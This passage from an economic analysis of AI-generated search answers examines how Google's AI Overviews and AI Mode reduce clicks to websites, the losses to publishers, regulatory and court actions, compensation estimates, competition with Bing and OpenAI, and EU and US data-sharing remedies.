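A third group had to use AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed in the study clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so clicks per question were even lower. They treat this result as exploratory because many people dropped out or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode. The remaining participants rated their satisfaction at only 2.9, but they had not chosen to use AI Mode.

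### Browsing records and Wikipedia

Records of ordinary browsing show a similar drop. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked a result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. People clicked a source cited in the overview on 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

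Google called the Pew work flawed and its set of queries skewed. One weakness in the method is that the researchers collected the results pages in April, weeks after people had seen them, and counted a click only if the person's next page appeared in those later results. They therefore missed clicks on links that had since dropped off the page. This probably helps explain why Pew's click rates are so much lower than those in the experiment. But it affects searches with and without AI Overviews alike, so the ratio between their click rates is more trustworthy than the rates, and that ratio is close to the one in the experiment.

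In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured the effect on Wikipedia over a longer period. AI Overviews launched across the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany or France that year. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the summaries reduce clicks, its articles should have lost more search visits than the same articles in German or French. The study compared about 500,000 articles in English and German.

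| Average search visits per article per month | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |

Visits fell in both languages, so most of the English decline had other causes. Dividing 84.3 by 89.2 gives 0.945, so English articles had about 5.5 percent fewer visits than they would have had if they had followed the German trend. The comparison with French gives 4.8 percent.

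Xu and colleagues cite a higher figure of about 15 percent, which is still in circulation but was replaced in the version of the study dated 27 October 2026. That version also reports 16.5 percent from a comparison with Japanese articles, but the comparison covers only three months after the launch, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use it only to confirm the direction of the effect.

Wikipedia's 5 percent isn't directly comparable to the experiment's 38 percent, because it averages over every search visit to the English edition, including visits from countries without AI Overviews and from searches that didn't trigger one. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 13 percent, compared with the experiment's 19 percent for all searches. The American decline was probably smaller than 13 percent, because AI Overviews reached other English-speaking readers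 later in 2024.

The Wikipedia result assumes that the language editions would have followed the same trend without AI Overviews. In the comparison with German, the result still holds if the two editions' trends drifted apart by up to 40 percent as much as in the worst month before the launch. That is a fairly thin margin, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AI Overviews cause the loss.

### Google's reply

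Google says that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Reid, the head of Google Search, has called the clicks from AI Overviews "higher-quality", meaning that these visitors stay longer and are more likely to buy something. In the revised experiment, hiding AI Overviews made little difference to how long visitors stayed, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they returned to Google. The experiment did not measure purchases.

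The claim about billions of clicks can be true even if websites are losing visits. Google generates nearly 7 billion AI Overviews a day, or about 48 billion a week. The table applies the click rates from the two American studies to all these Overviews, which is a rough assumption. It also uses Agarwal and Sen's later finding that links inside AI Overviews produce about 8 percent of clicks.

| What people click | Clicks per AI Overview | Clicks a week |
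|---|---|---|
| A link inside the overview, at Pew's rate | 0.01 | 0.5 billion |
| A link inside the overview, at Agarwal and Sen's rate | 0.03 | 1.5 billion |
| Any website link on the page | 0.38 | 18 billion |
| Any website link, if Google hid the overview | 0.61 | 29 billion |

By these figures, Google could truthfully report billions of clicks a week even though websites received 11 billion fewer than they would have without AI Overviews.

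To test its claim properly, Google could hide AI Overviews from a random group of users and publish how many clicks each group sent to outside websites, by type of site. It could do the same for AI Mode. Publishing the total number of clicks it sends to the web each year would also help, but that total could rise simply because people search more.

### Whether AI answers could run short of sources

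Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a possible feedback loop. AI answers depend on pages that other people write, and many of those people write because searches bring them visitors. If AI answers take the visitors away and nothing replaces them, some of these people will stop writing, and the answers will get worse.

AI answers depend on other people's pages, but a search engine doesn't need every page. The web has many guides to getting red wine out of a carpet, and most of them could disappear without making the answer worse. But a local newspaper's report on a council meeting may be the only account of what happened.

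Many people also write for reasons other than advertising. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6 percent of the pages that AI Overviews cited, so up to half may earn nothing from ads when someone visits. Companies want to sell their products, and governments have to publish their rules. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, though research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggests that they contribute more when more people read their articles. Discussion sites may even benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study that found comments on Reddit increased after its users were exposed to AI Overviews, perhaps because the overviews link to Reddit so often.

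Payments could make up for some of the lost visits. Under a licensing deal, the search company pays a publisher to use its content, and Reddit already has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Agarwal and Sen doubt that licensing would be enough, because small publishers have little bargaining power and payments don't bring new subscribers or a direct relationship with readers. They also note that Reddit has been hesitant to renew its deal. Another possibility is paid crawling, in which a website gives a crawler a page only if the crawler's operator pays for it. Websites would have little leverage over Google if blocking its crawler also removed them from ordinary search results.

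The evidence is thinnest on whether publishers are producing less. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after its traffic fell 90 percent, and a music site, Stereogum, that blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue. A survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, found a median year-over-year fall of 10 percent in visits from Google Search during eight weeks in mid-2025. These losses are serious, but they don't show how much less people now write, or whether AI answers have become less accurate as a result. Any such damage could take years to appear, because old pages stay in the index after their authors stop writing.

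### Regulators and courts

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in giving publishers control. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and the fine-tuning of AI models. Google has until early March 2027 to comply. It must also give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). These figures should show how many clicks publishers get from AI answers, but not how many visits they lose to them.

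The order does not require Google to pay publishers. In January the CMA planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether publishers needed help to get fair terms, according to its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). By June it was prepared to bring that work forward if necessary.

An opt-out may not bring back many visitors, because Google can write the answer from other websites. Suppose ten equally popular sites cover a topic. At the rates in the experiment, 1,000 searches with an AI Overview bring each site 38 visits, of which 3 come from links inside the overview. A site that opts out alone loses those 3 visits and falls to 35, because it still loses clicks to the overview above its result. If all ten opt out and Google then shows no overview, each gets 61 visits. A site with information that nobody else has is in a stronger position.

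The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Google announced an opt-out in June 2026, and the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether it was adequate, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). On 29 October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France, five French publishing and digital marketing groups added a complaint. Their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue. A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026,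 *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

Publishers have done worse in American courts. On 30 September 2026 Mehta, the judge in the government's case against Google, dismissed antitrust suits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety. The publishers argued that Google had in effect forced them to supply content for AI answers in return for search traffic. Mehta replied that they had only expected traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement", as quoted by Bryant (2026), in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. He also found that they had not shown AI Overviews to be a separate product from search, and that they had defined the market too vaguely, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. A federal court had already dismissed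 a similar suit earlier in the year, Rao (2026) noted in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

These rulings concern competition law. Copyright law may treat the lost visits differently, because courts deciding whether a use is fair can consider whether it replaces the original. Agarwal and Sen suggest their results could be relevant to copyright cases, though they take no position on whether Google has infringed.

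### What paying for pages would add to the cost of an answer

One way to put a price on the pages is to estimate the advertising revenue publishers lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a page view earns a publisher between 0.9 and 3.1 cents. They assume that a page has about five ad spaces, that advertisers fill 75 to 90 percent of them, and that the publisher keeps 70 percent of the revenue.

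In the experiment, each AI Overview reduced clicks to websites by about 0.24. If a click is worth 0.9 to 3.1 cents, websites lose 0.22 to 0.74 cents per answer. If only half of the lost visits would have gone to pages with ads, the loss is 0.11 to 0.37 cents.

The short AI Overview priced earlier costs 0.21 cents to compute at list prices. Fully compensating websites for lost ads would add 0.5 to 3.5 times that amount. For Google's nearly 7 billion AI Overviews a day, the compensation would total roughly $3 billion to $19 billion a year, compared with $224.5 billion of search revenue in 2025. This estimate excludes lost subscriptions, which would raise it. It also applies American click rates worldwide, which probably makes it too high.

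Paying publishers would also raise the number of new searches that Google needs to break even. In the earlier model, Google needs 9 new searches for every 100 that shift to AI answers if each answer earns as much as a keyword search and costs 0.3 cents more. Paying publishers between 0.11 and 0.74 cents per answer would raise that to between 12 and 38.

Paid crawling could cost Google much less, because Google can fetch a page once and use the copy in many answers. A publisher that gets one visitor for every 14 pages crawled would have to charge between 0.06 and 0.22 cents a page to match the ad revenue from that visitor. If Google paid 0.2 cents for a page and used it in 100 answers, the cost would be 0.002 cents per answer. Publishers would therefore earn far more if they were paid for each answer that uses their work than if they were paid for each crawl.

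## Why large platforms deploy answers that cost more

Google has put AI answers on about half of its searches, even though it pays for the computing behind each answer, earns less from a query in AI Mode than from a keyword search, and may be weakening the websites its answers depend on. Much of the reason is that a search company that holds back may lose users to a rival that doesn't. Microsoft tried to exploit this risk in February 2023.

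### Microsoft's bet against Google

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the fall in margins he predicted. Microsoft had earned $11 billion from search the year before, and he was willing to give up some of it for a chance at Google's much larger business. In The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times interview, he called the competition "asymmetric", since any margin Microsoft won in search was additional income, while Google had to defend all of its margin.

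The argument depends on AI answers raising costs for every search engine and on people switching to Bing. In the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), Microsoft's finance executives estimated what that switching would be worth. They said search advertising made up about 40 percent of a digital advertising market worth over half a trillion dollars, so each percentage point of the search advertising market was a $2 billion opportunity.

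If AI answers cost each company 10 percent of its search revenue, Microsoft would pay $1.1 billion, and Google would pay $16.2 billion on its 2022 revenue. If each point of the market brings in $2 billion of new revenue and leaves $1.2 billion after computing, payments to partners and other expenses, Microsoft would recover its cost by gaining less than one point. Google would need more than 13 points. Microsoft's whole search business was only about 5.5 points, so Google couldn't have recovered its cost even by taking every Bing user.

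When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked about the expense, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, replied that each new user would bring "incremental gross margin dollars" even at the higher cost. Her answer covers the profit from new users but leaves out the extra cost of the searches Bing already had. That omission mattered little because Bing had few searches. Hood also said that Bing would share its computing platform with Microsoft's other AI products, so the company didn't need to know in advance where demand would come from. If Bing didn't attract new users, Microsoft could use the chips for other products.

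Patel and Ahmad saw the same asymmetry in the first products. Google's chatbot, Bard, ran on a lightweight version of the company's LaMDA model. It answered faster than the new Bing but seemed much less capable. Patel and Ahmad concluded that a larger model would have cut Google's margins too much.

### What Bing gained

Bing lost market share in the first year, according to data from the web-analytics firm StatCounter compiled in *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026).

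| Year | Bing, worldwide | Bing, US | Google, worldwide | Google, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.20% | 6.91% | 92.08% | 87.21% |
| 2023 | 2.98% | 6.64% | 92.36% | 88.57% |
| 2024 | 3.75% | 7.38% | 90.65% | 87.72% |
| 2025 | 4.03% | 7.98% | 89.92% | 86.10% |
| 2026, to September | 4.85% | 9.53% | 90.42% | 85.39% |

Testifying in the antitrust case against Google in October 2023, Nadella denied that AI had dramatically shifted Bing's market share (Fortune, 2023). He blamed Google's position as the default on phones and computers. Microsoft stood to gain from a ruling against Google, so he had a reason to stress defaults, but StatCounter's figures for that year are consistent with his testimony. Google's lawyer countered that some people had switched from Bing to Google on devices where Bing was the default. Nadella later described his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to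 The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

Bing's worldwide share rose by about 63 percent between 2023 and 2026. Part of this rise may not reflect greater use of Bing, because StatCounter calculates share from the visits that search engines send to websites. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks across all Google searches by 19 percent. If that happened worldwide and Bing's clicks stayed the same, Bing's measured share would rise from 3.2 to 3.9 percent without anyone switching, which is about two-fifths of the increase since 2022.

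Microsoft has not, however, gained on Google in search advertising revenue. Its search advertising brought in $15.18 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to *Microsoft's search and ad sales, now with LinkedIn, gain 10% to $6.6bn* (Rijo, 2026). That was 38 percent more than the $11 billion of 2022, but Google's search revenue also grew 38 percent between 2022 and 2025. Microsoft's revenue was 6.8 percent of Google's at both the start and the end of these periods. In that last fiscal year, Microsoft's search advertising grew only 9 percent, while Google's search revenue was growing 17 to 19 percent in most quarters.

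Microsoft has made far more money from OpenAI, Google's other challenger, than from Bing. Its commercial arrangements with OpenAI produced $10.0 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, about two-thirds of what its search advertising earned in a full year. Microsoft no longer reports search advertising revenue separately, but combines it with revenue from LinkedIn's advertising and Premium subscriptions.

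### What a lost user costs Google

Google argues for AI answers by comparing them with losing a user, rather than with a cheaper keyword search. In the break-even model described earlier, a keyword search has a margin of 3.8 cents. An AI answer has a margin of 3.5 cents if it earns the same advertising revenue, and 1.5 cents if it earns half as much. The table applies these margins to 1,000 people who each make 100 searches a month.

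| What Google offers | People who leave | Monthly margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 0 | $3,800 |
| Keyword search only | 200 | $3,040 |
| AI answers, same advertising revenue | 0 | $3,500 |
| AI answers, half the advertising revenue | 0 | $1,500 |

If no users would leave without AI answers, adding them costs Google $300 a month. If 200 users would leave without them, adding them makes Google $460 a month better off. Google breaks even if the answers keep about 79 people, or 8 percent of users, from leaving.

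For answers that earn half as much, the result reverses only at 605 people. The threat of losing users can therefore justify AI Overviews much more easily than AI Mode, unless AI Mode also brings in many new queries.

Only the users who stay because of AI answers count toward their benefit. If 200 people would leave without AI answers and 120 would leave even with them, Google ends up with $3,080, which is $40 more than with keyword search alone.

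People can also move only some of their searches away from Google. Suppose 20 of a person's 100 monthly searches are commercial and earn Google 20 cents each, while the other 80 earn nothing. If the person takes only those 80 to ChatGPT, Google loses no advertising revenue and saves 16 cents in computing costs. The risk for Google is that the person then moves the commercial searches too. Putting AI answers on the 80 searches would cost Google 24 cents per person, which is worth paying if more than about 6 percent of people would otherwise take all their searches elsewhere.

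### How many people would really leave

The months after February 2023 are the closest thing to a test of whether AI answers make people switch search engines. Bing had AI answers, while Google offered them only to people who signed up for an experiment, yet Google's worldwide share rose slightly that year. People evidently don't switch quickly to get AI answers, at least not answers of the quality available in 2023.

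AI assistants are a stronger threat to Google than Bing is, and StatCounter doesn't count them. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Many of them ask for things that Google never sold advertising against, such as help with an email. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes AI answers as partly a complement to search, because they handle complex questions that search can't answer. A person can use ChatGPT for such requests and still use Google for everything else.

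Agarwal and Sen's experiment can't settle the matter either. Its estimate of the extra searches from AI Overviews was too imprecise to compare with the 8 percent needed to break even, and it lasted only two weeks, which is too short for many people to change their habits.

AI answers might even drive some people away. When the researchers made people use AI Mode, some looked for ways around it. Rijo notes that Google offers no setting to turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode. Such a setting would show how many people don't want them.

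AI Overviews are a reasonable form of insurance for Google even if the evidence that people would leave without them is fairly weak. An 8 percent chance of losing every user costs as much on average as the certain loss of 8 percent of users, and a company that fears the worst outcome would pay more than the average to avoid it. The same argument doesn't justify AI Mode on such weak evidence, because its threshold is about 60 percent if it earns half as much.

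### Advantages of scale

A large search company can also answer more cheaply than a small one. Suppose an index of the web costs $1 billion a year to maintain. Google, with 5 trillion searches a year, would pay 0.02 cents per search. A rival with 50 billion would pay 2 cents, which is more than most estimates of what the AI answer itself costs.

The rival can rent an index instead. At Google's price for developers, one grounding search and a short answer from Flash-Lite would cost about 1.5 cents. That is seven times the 0.21 cents calculated earlier for an AI Overview, which reuses a search Google has already done. But a rival may not need an index as large as Google's, since Google grounds its own models with FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents.

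High traffic could also let a search engine reuse more of its answers. A question that people ask Google 240 times a day would reach an engine with a thousandth of the traffic about once every four days. Storing each answer for an hour would eliminate 91 percent of Google's model runs for that question and about 1 percent of the small engine's. Google seems to reuse few answers, so this advantage is mostly unrealized.

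Google's own chips give it less of an advantage than they appear to. A rival that rents computing also pays for the cloud company's profit, so an hour that costs Google $1 might cost the rival $1.57. But while customers are waiting for chips, Google gives up about $1.57 in revenue for each hour it uses a chip for search instead of renting it out.

A large search engine's advertisers may be the hardest thing for a new engine to copy. In the pizza auction, the top advertiser paid $1.67 a click when a competitor bid below it and 56 cents when none did. A new engine with one bidder per search would earn about a third as much from the same click.

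Google's position may also make it harder for rivals to reach readers and get content. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that standalone AI services have no gateway comparable to Google Search, so Google could hinder their entry by placing its own answers prominently.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examines the supply of content. Until 2026 a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic, which some scholars call a tie. A legal claim against this condition would have to show that it kept some sites from leaving the overviews, and that publishers were paid less or rival answer engines suffered as a result. Google can reply that having one index and one condition spares it from negotiating with millions of sites. The opt-out that Google now offers helps test whether the condition kept sites from leaving. If few sites use it, the condition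 may have held few of them. But a site that leaves alone still loses clicks to overviews built from other sites, so staying doesn't mean that a publisher is content.

### How rivals pay for their answers

Several companies without Google's traffic also give AI answers, so scale is not the only factor in whether a company can afford them. Most of these companies rely on something other than search advertising.

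As of January 2025, Perplexity, a start-up built around AI answers, earned most of its revenue from subscriptions, which were hard to sell to people used to free search (Marketplace, 2025). It had also begun a small trial of sponsored questions. Someone asking for help with a CV might see a suggested question from Indeed, the hiring website, about how Indeed could help with the job search. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, said the company would never sell the answers themselves.

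Kagi charges its users and shows no ads. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and each search costs Kagi 1 cent. At 600 searches a month Kagi keeps $4, and at 1,500 it loses $5. An extra search earns such a company nothing, so it gains when people find what they want quickly or when it limits heavy users. Google earns more when people search more, if they also click on ads.

DuckDuckGo promises not to track its users and has long relied on Microsoft for many of its results and ads, which spares it most of the cost of an index. Its worldwide share rose from 0.65 percent in 2022 to 0.71 percent in 2026, while its American share fell from 2.40 to 1.73 percent. DuckDuckGo has survived Google's AI answers but hasn't gained from people who dislike them.

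Brave, a browser maker, built its own search index and charges other companies to use it, so it can spread the cost beyond its own users. StatCounter's figures in the compilation include neither Brave nor Kagi.

OpenAI comes closest to overcoming the barriers. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within 200 days their annualized revenue reached $1 billion. That rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate follows a peak in shopping and may not last.

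ChatGPT has also gained advertisers quickly. It has more than 100,000, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. This suggests that Google's existing advertisers protect it less than one might expect, since a business can easily buy ads on both. ChatGPT's ads may not work well yet. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some advertising agencies said they weren't seeing results.

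At $3 billion a year, ads bring OpenAI about $3 for each weekly user. If 5 billion people used Google, its 2025 search revenue would come to $45 per person. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI had $20 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing. It also cites a projection of $115 billion in capital spending by 2029. Larger rivals' scale has not kept OpenAI out of the market, but OpenAI has needed far more subscribers and investment than Kagi, Brave or DuckDuckGo ever had.

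### Better models for the people worth most to advertisers

Search engines earn more from some people's searches than from others'. Patel and Ahmad contrasted a woman in an American suburb with a male farmer in India. In a post included in their analysis, Patel imagined a "dystopia" in which the wealthy suburban mother gets the best search engine and everyone else gets a cheaper one.

Suppose a better model adds 0.5 cents to a search that otherwise costs 0.2 cents, and people who get it search 10 percent more. If each search earns 10 cents, the extra searches bring in 0.93 cents of margin per existing search, which more than covers the added 0.5 cents. If each search earns only 0.2 cents, the extra searches also lose money, and the engine is 0.55 cents worse off per existing search.

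Google doesn't appear to have limited AI answers to the users who are worth most to advertisers. Hydrogen is the default in AI Mode for everyone, and Google launched AI Mode in countries where it couldn't yet show ads in it. Coverage does differ by country, but the differences don't follow wealth. AI Overviews appeared on far fewer test searches in Iceland, a rich country, than in the United States. Icelandic's small number of speakers explains this better than a low value to advertisers does.

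Researchers might have missed smaller differences within a country. Xu and colleagues searched with a fresh browser and no history, so their results show what Google gives a user it knows nothing about. To test for unequal treatment, someone would have to create accounts with browsing histories typical of rich and poor users, ask the same questions from each, and compare the length and accuracy of the answers.

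Companies openly offer better service to people who pay. Google reserves Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode for subscribers. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's free and cheaper tiers, but promises always to offer a plan without them. These tiers sort people by willingness to pay, which is related to their value to advertisers but isn't the same. For example, a student can buy a subscription, while a wealthy person without one gets the default model. People also know which tier they are on, whereas a search engine could vary quality by advertising value without telling anyone.

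### Economic models of when to show an answer, and with what

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether a company should put an ad in its AI answer to each query. The person searching then uses the answer or goes elsewhere. In the paper's model, good experiences with ad-free answers add up until the person subscribes, while repeated ads make people more likely to stop using the product. Both kinds of answer have the same inference cost, so that cost doesn't affect which one earns more today. If only today's earnings mattered, any ad that earned something would beat no ad.

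The best policy is a cutoff: show the ad only if it earns more now than the ad-free answer is worth later. Zhang and colleagues find that strong rivals move the cutoff towards ad-free answers, and an example shows why. The model gives each option a score, v for the answer and w for going elsewhere, and the chance that the person uses the answer is:

e^v ÷ (e^v + e^w)

Suppose an ad-free answer scores 1 and an answer with an ad scores 0.5. Switching to a rival scores 0 if the rival is weak and 1 if it is strong. An ad earns 6 cents when the person uses the answer. When the person uses an ad-free answer, it raises the chance of a subscription by 0.025 percentage points, which is worth 5 cents if a subscriber is worth $200.

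| | Chance that the person uses the answer | Value if used | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival, with ad | 62% | 6¢ | 3.73¢ |
| Weak rival, no ad | 73% | 5¢ | 3.66¢ |
| Strong rival, with ad | 38% | 6¢ | 2.27¢ |
| Strong rival, no ad | 50% | 5¢ | 2.50¢ |

An answer with an ad does slightly better than an ad-free one when the rival is weak, but worse when the rival is strong. In simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but kept fewer users, and dropping the ads later didn't fully repair the damage.

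The result depends on people being able to switch freely. Someone whose phone opens Google by default may put up with more ads. OpenAI has been adding ads throughout 2026 while facing fierce competition. This doesn't contradict the theory, since it might have added even more without rivals, but it does show that advertising revenue remains a strong incentive.

In other models, a company can choose not to answer at all. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025) describes an AI service and a forum where people answer one another's questions. When the service declines to answer, some people go to the forum, and the service can later use their discussions to give better answers. Declining costs the service money at first, but in some cases it raises the service's total revenue, the benefit to users, or both.

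*Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly models the feedback loop between AI answers and the websites they draw on. In the model, website authors who lose visitors put in less effort, and people eventually use the search engine less. Using real click data, Wu and colleagues estimate that AI Overviews reduce a search engine's long-term profit, and that citing sources or paying their authors can raise it in a range of realistic situations. The estimate depends on how strongly authors respond to losing visitors, and the evidence on publishers showed that nobody has measured this well.

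Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, adds that visits not only fund pages but also show which sources people find useful. As AI answers remove those signals, ordinary search gets worse, and people rely on AI answers even more. Chan proposes royalties to replace lost visitors, with extra payments for sources on topics that many others depend on.

A company's size affects whether these arguments or the fear of losing users matters more to it. Suppose answering a question earns 2 cents now but does 3 cents of damage to future search results, shared among all engines in proportion to their traffic. An engine with 90 percent of searches would bear 2.7 cents of the damage and prefer not to answer, while one with 5 percent would bear 0.15 cents and answer. Once the small engine answers, a dominant engine like Google faces the damage anyway and may also lose the user. Competition can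 therefore push a dominant company to give answers it would otherwise withhold, and a monopolist might protect the web better than several rivals would.

### Sharing Google's search data

Regulators in Europe and the United States have ordered Google to give its rivals some of the data it gains from its scale. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms. Google must share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data from January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). Chatbots with search functions can also qualify for the data, so the decision could help OpenAI as well as DuckDuckGo (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*).

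According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), the full text gives rivals daily records, location data down to roughly county-sized areas, and five years of access at cost-based prices. Google had fought for rules that would have removed more than 90 percent of the unique queries. These are the rare, long questions on which AI answers appear most often and small engines have the least experience.

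Rare queries are also the most likely to identify someone. In May, Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, sent the Commission the board's comments on the plan. In an annex to the letter (Talus, 2026), the board stressed that the anonymisation protects only the person who typed the query. Privacy law still applies in full to anyone else mentioned in the data, and the board asked the Commission to monitor how well the measures work.

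In the American case, Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to give qualified competitors some of its index data and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. Google must also sell them search results and text ads on ordinary commercial terms. The text ads let rivals show ads without attracting enough bidders of their own. The index data and search results should narrow the gap between a rival's cost per answer and Google's, although neither set of rules gives rivals cheaper chips.

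AI answers make the click data less valuable. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by more than a third on the searches that triggered them. As Google answers more questions on its own page, it has fewer clicks to share, but it also loses the same information for its own ranking.

Better-informed rivals also give Google more reason to offer AI answers. In the example with 1,000 users, if ad revenue did not fall, AI answers lost money when 5 percent of users would have left without them and made money when 10 percent would have. Data sharing that raised that share from 5 to 10 percent would make the answers profitable. Regulators may welcome more AI answers if they are good, but they would also take more visitors from websites.

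In December 2025, before the Commission's decision, *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* concluded that earlier data-sharing remedies had "so far not yielded tangible results". European search shares in 2027 will be the first real test of the new rules, although StatCounter's figures will not count people who leave Google for a chatbot.
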